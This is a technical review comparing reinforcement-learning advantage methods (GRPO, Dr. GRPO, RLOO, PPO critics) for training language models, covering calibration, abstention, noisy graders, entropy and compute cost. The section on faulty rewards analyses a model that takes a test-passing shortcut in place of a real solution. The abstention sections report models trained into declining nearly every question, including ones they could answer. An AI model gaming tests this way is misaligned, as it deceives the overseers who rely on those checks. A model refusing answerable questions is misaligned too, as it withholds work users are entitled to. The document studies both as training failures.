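This leaves out the tiny constant that implementations add to the divisor. The target is correct only if every outcome produces the same spread. When likelier outcomes produce smaller spreads, the forecast becomes too sharp, as with two outcomes. Suppose three outcomes have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If their spreads were proportional to these probabilities, the target would be one third for each, which is too flat. If the spreads were 0.2, 0.1 and 0.4, the target would be 0.42, 0.50 and 0.08, which wrongly gives the second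 outcome the highest probability.

Ye and colleagues tested the division on GLM-4.5-Air, a model with 106 billion parameters that searched a dated news archive before each forecast. They trained it on 1,028 Polymarket events and tested it on 230 later ones. The Brier score for an event with several outcomes is the sum of the squared errors across those outcomes. It ranges from 0 to 2, and lower is better. The untrained model scored 0.731.

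| Reward used in training | With the division | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Negative Brier score | 0.763 | 0.673 |
| Log-likelihood | 0.779 | 0.687 |

In both cases, the model scored worse after training with the division than before training. The comparison with the log-likelihood reward is cleaner because, under the Brier reward, the model trained with the division also produced 121 unusable forecasts out of 3,188, compared with 3 for the model trained without it. These unusable forecasts explain about half the gap in scores. When Ye and colleagues kept only the forecasts that were valid for both versions, the division still significantly worsened the scores, but the share of cases in which the top forecast was correct did not differ significantly. The division mostly harmed calibration, and the forecasts were too sharp. The flattened and shifted forecasts remain a theoretical possibility.

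Dropping the division by the standard deviation does not fix calibration by itself. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-OSS-120B with Dr. GRPO's advantage and five different proper scoring rules. Expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.110 before training. Afterward it ranged from 0.043 with the log-likelihood to 0.095 with a rule that concentrates on forecasts near 50%. All five rules reward honest forecasts in theory, but they differ in how strongly they penalize particular errors. The main comparison had one training run per rule.

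### Confidence in the model's own answers

A model can also state how likely its own answer is to be correct. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a typical reward for this:

$$R=z-(c-z)^2$$

where $z$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $c$ is the stated confidence. Training of this kind typically uses GRPO with the division. *EmoCaliber* (2025), which trains a model to name the emotion in an image and state its confidence, follows Bereket and Leskovec and leaves the division out.

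The distortion should be weaker here, because responses in the same group can differ in correctness. In a mixed group, most of the spread comes from the difference between right and wrong answers, and all responses share one divisor. The exception is unanimous groups, where every answer is correct or every answer is wrong. If the model is right 80% of the time, 17% of groups of eight contain only correct answers. In such a group, a confidence of 0.8 earns a reward of 0.96 and a confidence of 0.9 earns 0.99. If half the responses state each, the division turns this difference of 0.03 into advantages of −1 and +1, which is enough to favor the overconfident statement on average. On hard questions, groups with only wrong answers similarly push confidence too low. Larger groups are unanimous less often, so the effect should shrink with group size.

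Confidence can also rise for reasons unrelated to the division. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026), GRPO with a reward for correctness alone raised Qwen3-8B's average confidence from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and a measure of overconfidence rose from 0.312 to 0.362. This reward gives no credit for honestly expressing doubt, and removing the division would not create an incentive to do so.

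### Declining to answer

Some developers let a model say "I don't know." A correct answer scores 1, declining scores 0 and a wrong answer scores $-w$. If the model's chance of being right is $q$, answering has a higher expected score than declining when $q-(1-q)w>0$, or $q>w/(1+w)$. With $w=4.5$, the model should answer only if its chance of being right is above about 82%.

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) show in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* that GRPO can cancel the effect of this penalty's size. Suppose the model declines so often that a group of eight responses contains only one answer. That answer's advantage is $\sqrt7\approx2.65$ if it is right and −2.65 if it is wrong, whatever the penalty, because the size of its own reward sets the group's standard deviation. At a 70% chance of being right, answering has an expected reward of −0.65 but an average advantage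 of +1.06. GRPO therefore favors answering when the chance of being right is above 50%, instead of above 82%.

When answers are common, the penalty under GRPO still makes the model answer less often. On questions between the two thresholds, the opposing pressures balance when the model answers roughly once per group, so the group size determines how often it guesses. RLOO and GRPO without the division keep the full penalty. Che and colleagues confirmed that the penalty stops mattering when answers are rare, but they trained only a four-parameter component that controlled whether a frozen 1.5-billion-parameter model answered.

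Keeping the penalty can cause a different failure. The same researchers trained the full model with RLOO on a mixture of easy and hard questions on which always answering would lose points on average. On 500 questions that it could answer, its median probability of answering fell from 1 to at most 0.008 within ten updates in all three runs. When forced to answer, it was still right 94–97% of the time. Because of the penalties on the hard questions, it had learned to decline the easy ones too. This did not happen when the researchers removed the reward signal from the hard questions. They recommend training the model to answer every question and state its confidence, and applying a confidence threshold only when people use it.

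GRPO can produce the same all-or-nothing behavior, so blanket refusal is not specific to one way of computing the advantage. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) used GRPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model on grade-school mathematics, starting from about 70% accuracy. At a quarter of the penalty that would make answering no longer worthwhile on average, the model declined 1–3% of test problems. At four times that penalty, it declined at least 99%, including every problem it had originally solved in all eight attempts. The penalty had this effect because the model initially answered nearly every problem, so its groups consisted mostly of answers.

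*TIAR* (2026) identifies a smaller side effect of giving a higher reward for declining on hard questions. The higher reward changes the group's mean and standard deviation, which changes the advantages of right and wrong answers. Accuracy fell by 0.76% compared with a fixed reward for declining. Changing the mean only changes the baseline, so any bias must come from the standard deviation.

### Graders that make mistakes

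Grading errors also make rewards uncertain, but they do not favor overconfidence in the same way, provided they affect each response independently. As *Checking the Checkers* (2026) points out, GRPO reinforces whatever the grader accepts, including wrong answers. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) gives the gap between the average advantages of correct and wrong responses under GRPO:

$$\frac{1-\text{FP}-\text{FN}}{\sigma}$$

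FP is the share of wrong answers that the grader accepts, FN is the share of correct answers that it rejects, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Without dividing by $\sigma$, the gap is the numerator. Training still favors correct answers as long as the numerator is positive.

Dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards makes the loss of signal from grading errors depend on a problem's difficulty. Suppose a grader accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of correct ones. Without the division, the gap between the average advantages of correct and wrong answers falls to 70% of its error-free size on every problem. With the division, it falls to 70% on a problem with a 50% success rate, but to 45% on one with a 5% success rate, where the false acceptances increase the spread of the rewards. Grading errors therefore cancel part of the extra weight that GRPO gives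 to hard problems.

El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025) prove in *Noise-corrected GRPO* that grading errors lower the final success rate of both GRPO and Dr. GRPO. Estimating how often the grader makes each kind of mistake and correcting the rewards accordingly raised accuracy by up to 6.7 percentage points in mathematics and 1.5 in programming. They did not measure whether the correction also changed the models' confidence.

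## Does the choice of advantage change a model's range of solutions and its reasoning habits?

Reinforcement learning can make a model more accurate while narrowing the range of problems it can solve with many attempts. This seems to happen with both learned critics and group baselines, and neither is consistently better in the one direct comparison here. The clearest difference in reasoning habits is that GRPO collapsed into repetitive text in an experiment where PPO did not. Most of the other evidence comes from GRPO alone, so it cannot show whether a critic would have helped.

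### Measuring the range of solutions

Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability over the possible next tokens:

$$H(s)=-\sum_a \pi_\theta(a\mid s)\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$$

With four equally likely tokens, the entropy is log 4, or 1.39. If one token has a probability of 0.97 and the other three have 0.01 each, the entropy is 0.17. Researchers track the average entropy over many tokens during training and call a rapid fall "entropy collapse".

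Low entropy is not always harmful, because a model that reliably gives the correct answer does not need to vary it. A more direct measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ sampled responses is correct. For a problem with success rate $p$, this is $1-(1-p)^k$. Suppose one model solves each of two problems half the time, while another always solves the first and never the second. Both have an average pass@1 of 50%. With 16 attempts at each problem, the first model almost certainly solves both, but the second still solves only one.

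### PPO and GRPO side by side

In *NGRPO*, Nan, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, on MATH problems with each method. They sampled 256 responses to every test problem. AMC23 is another American competition, easier than AIME.

| Test | Method | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@64 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | PPO | 9.8% | 26.9% | 35.6% | 46.7% |
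| AIME 2025 | GRPO | 10.0% | 26.8% | 37.6% | 53.3% |
| AMC23 | PPO | 59.6% | 85.2% | 93.9% | 97.5% |
| AMC23 | GRPO | 59.9% | 82.6% | 90.2% | 95.0% |
| MATH | PPO | 76.9% | 91.7% | 94.5% | 96.1% |
| MATH | GRPO | 76.2% | 90.1% | 93.1% | 95.2% |

GRPO's apparently large lead on AIME comes from a test of only 30 problems. GRPO solved 16 of them at least once and PPO solved 14. PPO's leads are smaller but more consistent. It was ahead on AMC23 at every $k$ above 1, and on MATH at every $k$, by 0.7 to 1.7 points.

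A second experiment suggests that the AIME gap between PPO and GRPO could be due to chance. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling Implicit Advantage Symmetry*, also trained this model on MATH with GRPO and got a pass@256 of 46.7% on AIME 2025, the same as PPO's in the table. The two GRPO results therefore differ by as much as the PPO and GRPO results in the table.

Yu, Chen and colleagues also tested the model before reinforcement learning and measured a pass@256 of 46.7% on AIME 2025, 100% on AMC23 and 96.3% on MATH. The PPO scores in the table are no higher on any of the three, although PPO's pass@1 is far above the original model's. The two studies may have sampled responses differently, so small gaps mean little. Still, the comparison suggests PPO, like GRPO, made the model more reliable without letting it solve more problems. In Nan and colleagues' experiment, entropy also fell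 throughout training under both methods.

### Why variety can fall with either baseline

A formula for the change in entropy helps explain why both methods narrow the policy. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Exploration via Unified Entropy Control for Reinforcement Learning*, take it from earlier work. It applies to a softmax policy trained with the natural policy gradient, a variant that measures the size of a step by how much the probabilities change. For a small step of size $\eta$,

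$$\Delta H\approx-\eta\;\mathbb{E}_s\,\operatorname{Cov}_a\left[\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s),\,A(s,a)\right]$$

Entropy falls when more likely tokens have higher advantages. Suppose the policy chooses one token with a probability of 0.8 and another with 0.2. If it succeeds 90% of the time after the likely token and 40% after the other, the advantages are +0.1 and −0.4. The covariance between log-probability and advantage is +0.11, so entropy falls. If the success rates are swapped, the advantages are −0.1 and +0.4, the covariance is −0.11, and entropy rises. A pretrained model's likely tokens are often its better ones, so entropy often falls.

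A baseline subtracts the same number from the advantage of every possible next token, which leaves the covariance unchanged. So the formula predicts the same average change in entropy for a critic and a group mean, as long as neither biases the advantages.

Noise can reduce variety too. If three answers are equally good and equally likely, the entropy over them is at its maximum, so any chance preference for one lowers it. A more accurate baseline makes these random shifts smaller, so a good critic could in principle preserve more variety. PPO's small leads on AMC23 and MATH would fit this explanation, but its result on AIME would not.

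Several GRPO experiments clearly show the narrowing but do not test a critic. In *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained three models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters with GRPO on grade-school mathematics. After training, both pass@16 and pass@32 were lower than the starting model's in 15 of 18 comparisons. The smallest model's entropy on graduate-level science questions fell substantially during training.

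Evolution strategies, an alternative to GRPO, make random changes to the model's weights, score each altered model and move the weights toward the changes that scored well. In one comparison using the same amount of computation, GRPO raised pass@1 more on average, but evolution strategies reached a higher pass@16 and pass@32 and changed entropy only modestly. Like GRPO, evolution strategies subtract the mean reward and divide by the standard deviation, though across altered models instead of responses, so standardizing rewards is not enough by itself to narrow a model's range of solutions. Dr. GRPO, which leaves out the division, still narrowed the range in tests by Yu, Chen and colleagues. Its pass@256 matched GRPO's on AIME 2025 and MATH. On AMC23 it was 2.5 points higher than GRPO's but still below the original model's.

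Some remedies work without a critic. When every response to a problem fails, Wang, Wei and colleagues sample more responses at a higher temperature, which flattens the token probabilities, and keep the better ones. They also train repeatedly on successful responses to stop entropy from growing too much. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, their method averaged 53.6% accuracy across seven tests, compared with 50.3% for GRPO, and also improved pass@k.

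### Weighting right and wrong answers unequally

Yu, Chen and colleagues argue that GRPO limits exploration because its advantages add up to zero in each group. They treat each complete response $b$ as a single choice with its own logit $h_b$, the number that the softmax turns into a probability. One update changes it by

$$\Delta h_b=\eta\left[\mathbb{1}(b\in\mathcal{G})\,A_b-C\,\pi_b\right]$$

where $\mathcal{G}$ is the sampled group, $C$ is the sum of its advantages and $\pi_b$ is the probability of $b$. The first term applies only to responses in the group. Under GRPO $C$ is zero, so the logit of a response outside the group does not move.

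Suppose one response in eight is correct, which gives advantages of 2.65 and −0.38. Dividing the positive advantage by ten makes $C$ about −2.4, so responses outside the group gain in proportion to their probability. Multiplying the original positive advantage by ten instead makes $C$ about +24, so responses outside the group lose. The formula treats right and wrong answers outside the group alike because the trainer has not scored them.

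The researchers tried both changes on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with groups of eight:

| Advantages of correct responses | Entropy during training | Effect on pass@k |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplied by 10 | Fell fastest | Clearly worse on AIME 2025 and MATH above $k=16$ |
| Unchanged (GRPO) | Fell | Below the original model on AMC23 and MATH at $k=256$ |
| Divided by 10 | Rose | Better than GRPO on all three tests, level with the original model at $k=256$ |

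In a control experiment, encouraging entropy alone to the same level reduced performance and produced repetitive text. Dividing by ten could make training unstable in its later stages.

These results do not mean that unequal weights point toward different answers on average. Suppose a correct response has an advantage of $a$ and a wrong one $-b$. With rewards of 1 and 0, both equal $(a+b)R-b$, and the constant $-b$ is just a baseline. Leaving aside clipping and the division by length, the average update for a problem therefore keeps its direction. Its size changes by a factor of

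$$\beta(1-p)+p$$

where $\beta$ multiplies the correct responses' advantages and $p$ is the success rate. With $\beta=0.1$, the factor is 0.19 at a success rate of 10% and 0.91 at 90%, so hard problems lose weight relative to easy ones. More emphasis on hard problems therefore cannot explain the better pass@k.

Sampling noise is a more likely explanation, because a large positive weight strongly favors whichever correct response the model happened to sample over equally good ones it did not. Training the model to avoid the mistakes it sampled leaves more of the alternatives open.

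Yu, Chen and colleagues turned this into a method that gives correct responses less weight only while the model's average reward is low, and shifts emphasis from easy problems to hard ones as the reward rises. Adding it to GRPO raised pass@1 on MATH from 76.5% to 78.3% and pass@256 on AIME 2025 from 46.7% to 56.7%.

*NGRPO* produces a similar imbalance by adding an imaginary response with the maximum reward when it computes a group's mean and standard deviation. With one correct response in eight, the correct response's advantage falls from 2.65 to 1.87, and the advantage of each wrong response falls from −0.38 to −0.53. If all eight are wrong, each gets −0.35 instead of zero. The method also clips increases in probability less tightly than decreases, to keep training stable.

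NGRPO's pass@256 was 60.0% on AIME 2025, 100% on AMC23 and 96.5% on MATH, higher than PPO's and GRPO's on all three. Most of the improvement over GRPO did not depend on groups in which every response fails, although Nan and colleagues emphasize learning from those groups. On a measure that combines all values of $k$, GRPO scored 28.3 on AIME 2025, NGRPO without those groups scored 30.5, and full NGRPO scored 31.3.

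A critic can also produce positive and negative advantages of different average sizes. *Start Classifying* (2026) reports that with an ordinary PPO critic at $\lambda=1$, positive advantages averaged +0.23 and negative ones −0.60. With a critic that predicts a distribution over possible rewards, both averaged about 0.46 in size. The gap alone does not show that failures had more total influence. If 72% of the tokens came from correct responses, the positive and negative totals would be equal in size, and GRPO's positive and negative advantages would differ in average size by almost the same ratio.

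With a critic, the penalty for failure also depends on the prompt's difficulty. In *S3AC* (2026), where failed responses earned −1, long failures had average advantages near zero on hard prompts and below −1 on easy ones. An accurate critic predicts a low reward on a hard prompt, so a failure there does little to move the model toward other solutions. NGRPO gives every response in an all-wrong group a negative advantage, however hard the problem.

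### Repetition

*Open-Reasoner-Zero* chose PPO partly because GRPO kept breaking down. In a comparison using its setup for a 7-billion-parameter model, GRPO's reward became unstable around step 240, and soon nearly all its responses were repetitive and hit the length limit. PPO remained stable through the 400 steps shown, with little repetition.

The researchers attribute this to the critic recognizing repetition. In one example, the model correctly solves a problem about adjacent playing cards and then writes the same fraction over and over. The critic's predictions are lower in the repetitive part than in the coherent part. The researchers also identified all tokens after the start of the first notable repetition in each response. For most of training, PPO gave these tokens a more negative average advantage than GRPO would have.

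The low predictions are good evidence that the critic detected the problem, but they do not explain the more negative advantages. At $\lambda=1$ the advantage is $R-V(s_t)$, so a lower prediction makes it higher. Suppose the model solves a problem half the time, the critic predicts 0.6 just before a loop begins and 0.1 inside it, and the response fails:

| Token | PPO, $\lambda=1$ | Dr. GRPO |
|---|---|---|
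| Starts the loop | −0.6 | −0.5 |
| Continues the loop | −0.1 | −0.5 |

The critic concentrates the penalty on the start of the loop and reduces it afterward. If its predictions were accurate, the average advantage deep inside loops would be about zero, because the average reward from there would match the prediction. The more negative averages under PPO suggest the critic still overestimated the chance of success in repetitive text. Differences in scale may also have contributed, since the PPO figures are normalized over the batch.

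The update depends on how the advantage of repeating compares with the advantage of stopping at the same point, so an average over repetitive tokens does not directly measure what the policy learns.

The collapse is stronger evidence, but it does not isolate the critic's effect, because standard GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation and PPO does not. Such a collapse is also not inevitable, since other researchers have trained GRPO models for long periods without one.

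### Bad steps in correct answers

GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, so reinforcing a correct response also reinforces any mistaken steps the model corrected along the way. This may teach the model to make such mistakes more often.

The choice of advantage should not change a model's range of solutions or its reasoning habits over enough samples, because the shared advantage still averages out to the right direction. *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) proves this for very large groups, up to a scale factor that varies by prompt.

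Suppose a model is equally likely to check its work or to guess at some point in a problem. Checking leads to a correct answer 80% of the time and guessing 60%. The success rate at the prompt is 50%, so Dr. GRPO gives each correct response +0.5 and each wrong one −0.5. The average advantage is then +0.3 for checking and +0.1 for guessing. Although both are positive, the two probabilities must add up to 1, so the update makes checking more likely and guessing less likely.

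The difficulty is how many samples this takes. The table gives the number of visits to this point at which the average update equals its own standard error, so that the signal is as large as the noise:

| Advantage | Visits needed |
|---|---|
| Dr. GRPO | 24 |
| PPO, $\lambda=1$, accurate critic | 20 |
| PPO, $\lambda=0$, accurate critic | 1 |

With $\lambda=1$, even a perfect critic helps only a little here, because a lucky guess still has a positive advantage. The large benefit comes from bootstrapping, which works only if the critic's predictions change with individual steps.

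The critics that Li and colleagues studied gave nearly the same prediction throughout a response. *SPPO* (2026) describes a critic that distinguished correct from incorrect responses only near the end, so it did not penalize the intermediate steps of incorrect ones. In an example from *S3AC*, by contrast, the critic's prediction rose when the model found the candidate values and again when it found the requested term.

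The task can also determine which reasoning habits training reinforces. In *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, stricter versions of a task made the reward depend more on useful reasoning steps. GRPO then shifted the model toward deriving its answers, and its strategies carried over better to unfamiliar problems, even though training computed the advantage in the same way.

### Questioning and self-checking

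Models trained with either method question and check their own work. *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, which used PPO, searched responses for five expressions that suggest reflection, such as "wait" and "recheck". Throughout training, correct responses containing one of these expressions were longer than the average response, and both lengths grew. This shows that the model gave reflective answers, but not that PPO made them more common. Longer responses also have more chances to contain one of the expressions.

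Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, studied such habits in more detail. They used another language model to label the reasoning in answers to 8,262 problems. DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek trained with GRPO, was compared with DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary chat model built on the same base model. After adjusting for the problem and the length of the reasoning, the researchers found these differences in how often each behavior appeared:

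| Behavior | Increase in DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|
| Asking a question and then answering it | 34.5 percentage points |
| Shifting to another perspective | 21.3 percentage points |
| Reconciling conflicting views | 19.1 percentage points |

These differences do not measure the effect of GRPO alone, because DeepSeek-R1 also learned from written examples of reasoning.

A controlled experiment in the same paper gives better evidence about the cause. Kim and colleagues trained small models on arithmetic puzzles and on identifying misinformation, and rewarded only accuracy and the correct format. A base model began to question itself and shift perspective, so rewarding correct answers can be enough to produce self-questioning. Models first trained on example conversations improved faster than those first trained on monologues, especially early in reinforcement learning. The experiment doesn't show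 whether a critic makes self-questioning more or less likely.

### When the reward is wrong

Neither kind of advantage corrects a faulty reward. Suppose a programming model attempts an honest solution 90% of the time, and 20% of these attempts pass the tests. The other 10% of the time, it uses a shortcut that always passes the tests without solving the problem. The expected reward is 0.28, so the shortcut has an advantage of +0.72 and honest attempts have an average advantage of −0.08. An accurate critic and a large group both arrive at these numbers because they estimate the grader's reward, not the quality of the work.

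More precise credit does not help when a shortcut earns the reward. An accurate critic would predict a reward of 1 as soon as the shortcut was certain to pass, so bootstrapping would credit the tokens that began it. A group baseline would spread the same credit over the whole response. The formulas do not show which method would lead a model to adopt the shortcut sooner in practice, and the comparisons of PPO and GRPO in *NGRPO* and *Open-Reasoner-Zero* did not test this.

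Training data can also produce habits that look like effects of the method. *Open-Reasoner-Zero* reports that the released DAPO model often answered multiple-choice questions with a whole number, even when none of the options was one. The DAPO model scored 16.0% on a set of graduate-level science questions, while the paper's PPO-trained model, built on the same base model, scored 55.5%. The paper suggests that DAPO's training data may be the cause, because every answer in it had been converted to a whole number to make grading easier.

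## When is a critic worth its cost?

A critic is most useful when each update has only a few responses to learn from. With enough responses, a group baseline usually does as well and takes less computation. Wei and colleagues drew this conclusion from more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. The runs used the same policy objective for PPO and GRPO, and the comparisons matched the number of responses per update (the batch size). The case for a critic is stronger in long agent tasks, because responses take a lot of computation to generate and some take far longer than others.

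### Larger batches reduce noise but not bias

Optimizers such as AdamW largely ignore the size of a gradient, so Wei and colleagues compare only its direction. They describe each method by two numbers. The alignment $c$ is the cosine of the angle between the method's average gradient and the true gradient, which is 1 when the two point the same way. The noise scale $\nu$ is the variance of the gradient from one response, divided by the squared length of the average gradient. With a batch of $B$ responses, the expected cosine between the estimated gradient and the true one is approximately

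$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1+\nu/B}}$$

A larger batch shrinks $\nu/B$ but cannot raise the cosine above $c$. Subtracting the group mean only rescales RLOO's unbiased gradient, so $c=1$. Bootstrapping from an inaccurate critic lowers $c$ but can also lower $\nu$.

Suppose GRPO has an alignment of 1 and a noise scale of 400, while PPO has an alignment of 0.8 and a noise scale of 100:

| Batch size | 16 | 128 | 433 | 1,024 | 4,096 |
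|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| PPO | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.79 |

PPO points closer to the true gradient in small batches and GRPO in large ones. Let $\kappa=(c_{\text{PPO}}/c_{\text{GRPO}})^2$, which is 0.64 here. Setting the two cosines equal and solving for $B$ gives the crossover:

$$B^*=\frac{\kappa\,\nu_{\text{GRPO}}-\nu_{\text{PPO}}}{1-\kappa}=\frac{0.64\times400-100}{1-0.64}\approx433$$

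If PPO bootstrapped less, its alignment might rise to 0.95 and its noise scale to 200, which would move the crossover to about 1,650. If both methods had the same alignment and PPO had less noise, GRPO would keep getting closer to PPO but never overtake it. The crossover also grows in proportion to the noise, so a longer task that doubled both noise scales would double the crossover.

Wei and colleagues checked this account on two simulated control tasks, balancing a pendulum and making a two-legged robot run. Both tasks are small enough to estimate the true gradient from about two million attempts. The formula's predictions had a median error of 0.015 for the pendulum and 0.003 for the robot. On the robot task, PPO's alignment was lower than GRPO's in every comparison after the start of training, but its noise scale was lower in only 66 of 90 comparisons, so a critic does not always reduce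 noise. GRPO's noise scale rose from 144 for episodes of five actions to 4,032 for episodes of 200.

The training results followed the same pattern. On the pendulum task, GRPO overtook heavily bootstrapped PPO at a batch size of 4 when episodes had 5 actions, 256 when they had 25, and 65,536 when they had 200. On the robot task with 200 actions, lightly bootstrapped PPO still outperformed GRPO at the largest batch size tested.

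### Mathematics and terminal tasks

For mathematics, Wei and colleagues trained a base model with 3 billion parameters on 10,000 problems, with responses of up to 4,096 tokens. PPO used one response per problem and GRPO up to 16. PPO used length-adaptive GAE with $\alpha$ at 0.1, 0.5 or 1.5, and relied most on the critic at 0.1. The average scores on five tests were:

| Batch size | GRPO | PPO, $\alpha=0.1$ | PPO, $\alpha=0.5$ | PPO, $\alpha=1.5$ |
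|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40.3% | 42.4% | 43.0% | 41.5% |
| 16 | 43.3% | 44.7% | 45.2% | 44.3% |
| 64 | 44.9% | 45.9% | 45.7% | 45.8% |
| 256 | 46.5% | 46.0% | 47.3% | 47.2% |
| 1,024 | 48.3% | 46.3% | 48.1% | 47.9% |
| 4,096 | 48.1% | 46.9% | 48.2% | 48.1% |

Wei and colleagues count a method as ahead only if its margin is more than twice the standard error. By this criterion, GRPO overtook PPO with $\alpha=0.1$ at a batch size of 1,024. It caught up with PPO with $\alpha=1.5$ at 256 and PPO with $\alpha=0.5$ at 1,024, but never overtook either.

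PPO's lead at the smallest batch size may come partly from GRPO's small groups rather than from finer credit assignment. GRPO had to use groups of two there. At any success rate, both responses get the same reward in at least half of such groups on average, and GRPO learns nothing from those groups.

The second experiment trained a 4-billion-parameter model on about 14,000 tasks that it carried out by typing commands in a computer terminal. An attempt could take 64 turns and fill 65,536 tokens. These are the average scores on two terminal benchmarks:

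| Batch size | GRPO | PPO, $\alpha=0.5$ | PPO, $\alpha=1.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 29.1% | 33.8% | 32.0% |
| 512 | 32.9% | 37.5% | 38.8% |
| 2,048 | 38.9% | 39.1% | 38.5% |

PPO's lead was larger here, and GRPO caught up only at 2,048. The delay fits the theory, but the two experiments also differ in model, task and training method, so they do not isolate the effect of longer responses.

The results on terminal tasks come from one training run per setting. Their standard errors, between 0.5 and 0.9 points, come from repeated tests of the same trained models, so they exclude variation between training runs. The critic also received each task's grading tests and the intended final state of the computer. In mathematics, similar extra information barely changed accuracy, but Wei and colleagues did not test a terminal critic without it. They used one starting model in each experiment and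 did not vary the size of the critic. They also ran GRPO only with division by the group's standard deviation, so it is unclear where Dr. GRPO would catch up.

### How many responses must a critic save?

At the small end of the terminal experiment, the critic saved more compute than it used. PPO with $\alpha=0.5$ and 128 responses per update matched GRPO with 512, using an estimated 91 GPU-hours instead of 342. Pretraining the critic adds about 50 GPU-hours, which brings PPO's total to about 141, still less than half of GRPO's. Several runs can also share one pretrained critic.

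At 2,048 responses per update, where the methods tied, GRPO needed 18–29% less computation, so PPO used 1.2 to 1.4 times as much for the same number of responses. A critic therefore saves computation only if GRPO would need more than 1.2 to 1.4 times as many responses to reach the same score.

The terminal scores do not show that critics stop being useful at large budgets. PPO with $\alpha=1.5$ reached 38.8% with 512 responses per update, about the same as GRPO's 38.9% with 2,048. But on 500 held-out tasks like those in training, the same PPO model scored 62.3% and the same GRPO model 70.8%. The larger batch therefore improved performance on tasks like those in training, but not on the two benchmarks.

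The less time responses take to generate, the more of them a critic has to save to justify its own training time. *CAPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) timed PPO on WebShop, a simulated online store where an agent typically finishes in four or five actions. Each iteration took 195 seconds: 14 to generate responses, 77 to update the policy and 105 to update the critic. Without the critic, the same iteration would take about 91 seconds, so GRPO could use more than twice as many responses in the same time. In Wei and colleagues' terminal runs, generation made up about 80% of GRPO's cost, so training a critic would add proportionally less.

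Wei and colleagues' figures also exclude GPU idle time and the cost of the sandboxes, the isolated computers in which the agents work. That cost grows with the number of responses, so including it would favor whichever method needs fewer.

### Waiting for the slowest response

In the simplest training loop, the software generates a whole batch of responses, then updates the policy and starts again. Processors that finish early sit idle until the longest response ends. This wastes a lot of time on agent tasks, where one attempt may take three commands and another 300. Asynchronous training avoids the wait by generating responses and updating the policy at the same time.

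Because GRPO uses a group baseline, it cannot compute any advantage in a group until every response in it has finished. If one response in ten is slow, 57% of groups of eight contain at least one slow response. The policy keeps changing while the finished responses wait, so they come from an older version of the model by the time they enter an update. PPO with one response per prompt can use each response as soon as it is complete.

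Some settings allow only one response per prompt, which makes a group baseline impossible. For example, a user makes a request once, and an agent that has changed a live database cannot always restore it to try again.

Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Li2SAO*, measured the waiting time. The researchers, at the Chinese retailer JD.com, trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 500 steps on eight GPUs, with 128 responses per step. Training was asynchronous for both methods, and the times include updates to the critic:

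| Method | GPUs for training and generation | Mathematics, single turn | Mathematics with Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, groups of 8 | 4 and 4 | 51.5 hours | 48.7 hours |
| GRPO, groups of 8 | 2 and 6 | 36.4 hours | 39.6 hours |
| Critic, one response per prompt | 4 and 4 | 31.8 hours | 35.5 hours |

The critic-based method was 27–38% faster than GRPO when both divided their GPUs the same way, but only 10–13% faster when GRPO had more GPUs on generation. Some of the remaining gap on single-turn problems may come from response length, because GRPO's responses grew longest there. Even so, the reduction in waiting time more than offset the critic's extra computation. Wei and colleagues' estimates would not include this saving.

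### SAO and the open model GLM-5.2

*Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces SAO, a training method built around one response per prompt. It combines a critic with a new clipping rule for responses from older versions of the policy.

The clipping rule compares a token's current probability with the probability stored when the token was generated. Unlike ordinary PPO, SAO drops a token whenever the ratio of the two leaves a fixed range, whatever the sign of the advantage. With the range used for mathematics, SAO keeps a token generated with probability 0.10 only while its current probability is between 0.07 and 0.60.

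SAO makes four changes to how the critic learns and assigns credit:

- The critic gets two updates for each update of the policy, so that it can keep up.
- The critic's attention layers stay frozen, because they caused most of the instability in its training.
- The critic is pretrained on a large amount of data before the policy starts to learn.
- GAE skips text that the environment wrote, such as the output of a command.

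The policy did not choose the tokens in a command's output, so they get no advantage, and GAE skips them by linking the last token of one action directly to the first token of the next. Suppose the critic predicts 0.5 just before the last token of a command and 0.8 once the command's output is visible. The rise of 0.3 becomes that token's residual, which also contributes to the advantages of earlier tokens through $\lambda$.

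Hou and colleagues trained a model with 30 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active per token, to solve competition problems with the help of Python. Each update used 128 responses, which came from 128 problems under SAO and 16 under GRPO.

| Method | AIME 2025 | BeyondAIME | HMMT 2025 | IMOAnswerBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 80.4% | 53.3% | 75.2% | 53.3% |
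| GRPO | 84.2% | 54.8% | 76.0% | 55.8% |
| GRPO with the new clipping rule | 93.5% | 70.8% | 84.0% | 70.0% |
| SAO | 97.3% | 74.8% | 88.3% | 74.0% |

Most of SAO's lead over ordinary GRPO comes from its clipping rule, which is separate from the critic. On AIME 2025, adding the rule to GRPO raised the score by 9.3 points, and the rest of SAO added another 3.8. On the other three tests, the rule accounted for 65–80% of the total difference. Ordinary GRPO collapsed after about 160 steps, so much of the rule's benefit came from allowing training to continue. Wei and colleagues used a similar rule for both PPO and GRPO, so differences in clipping affect their comparison less.

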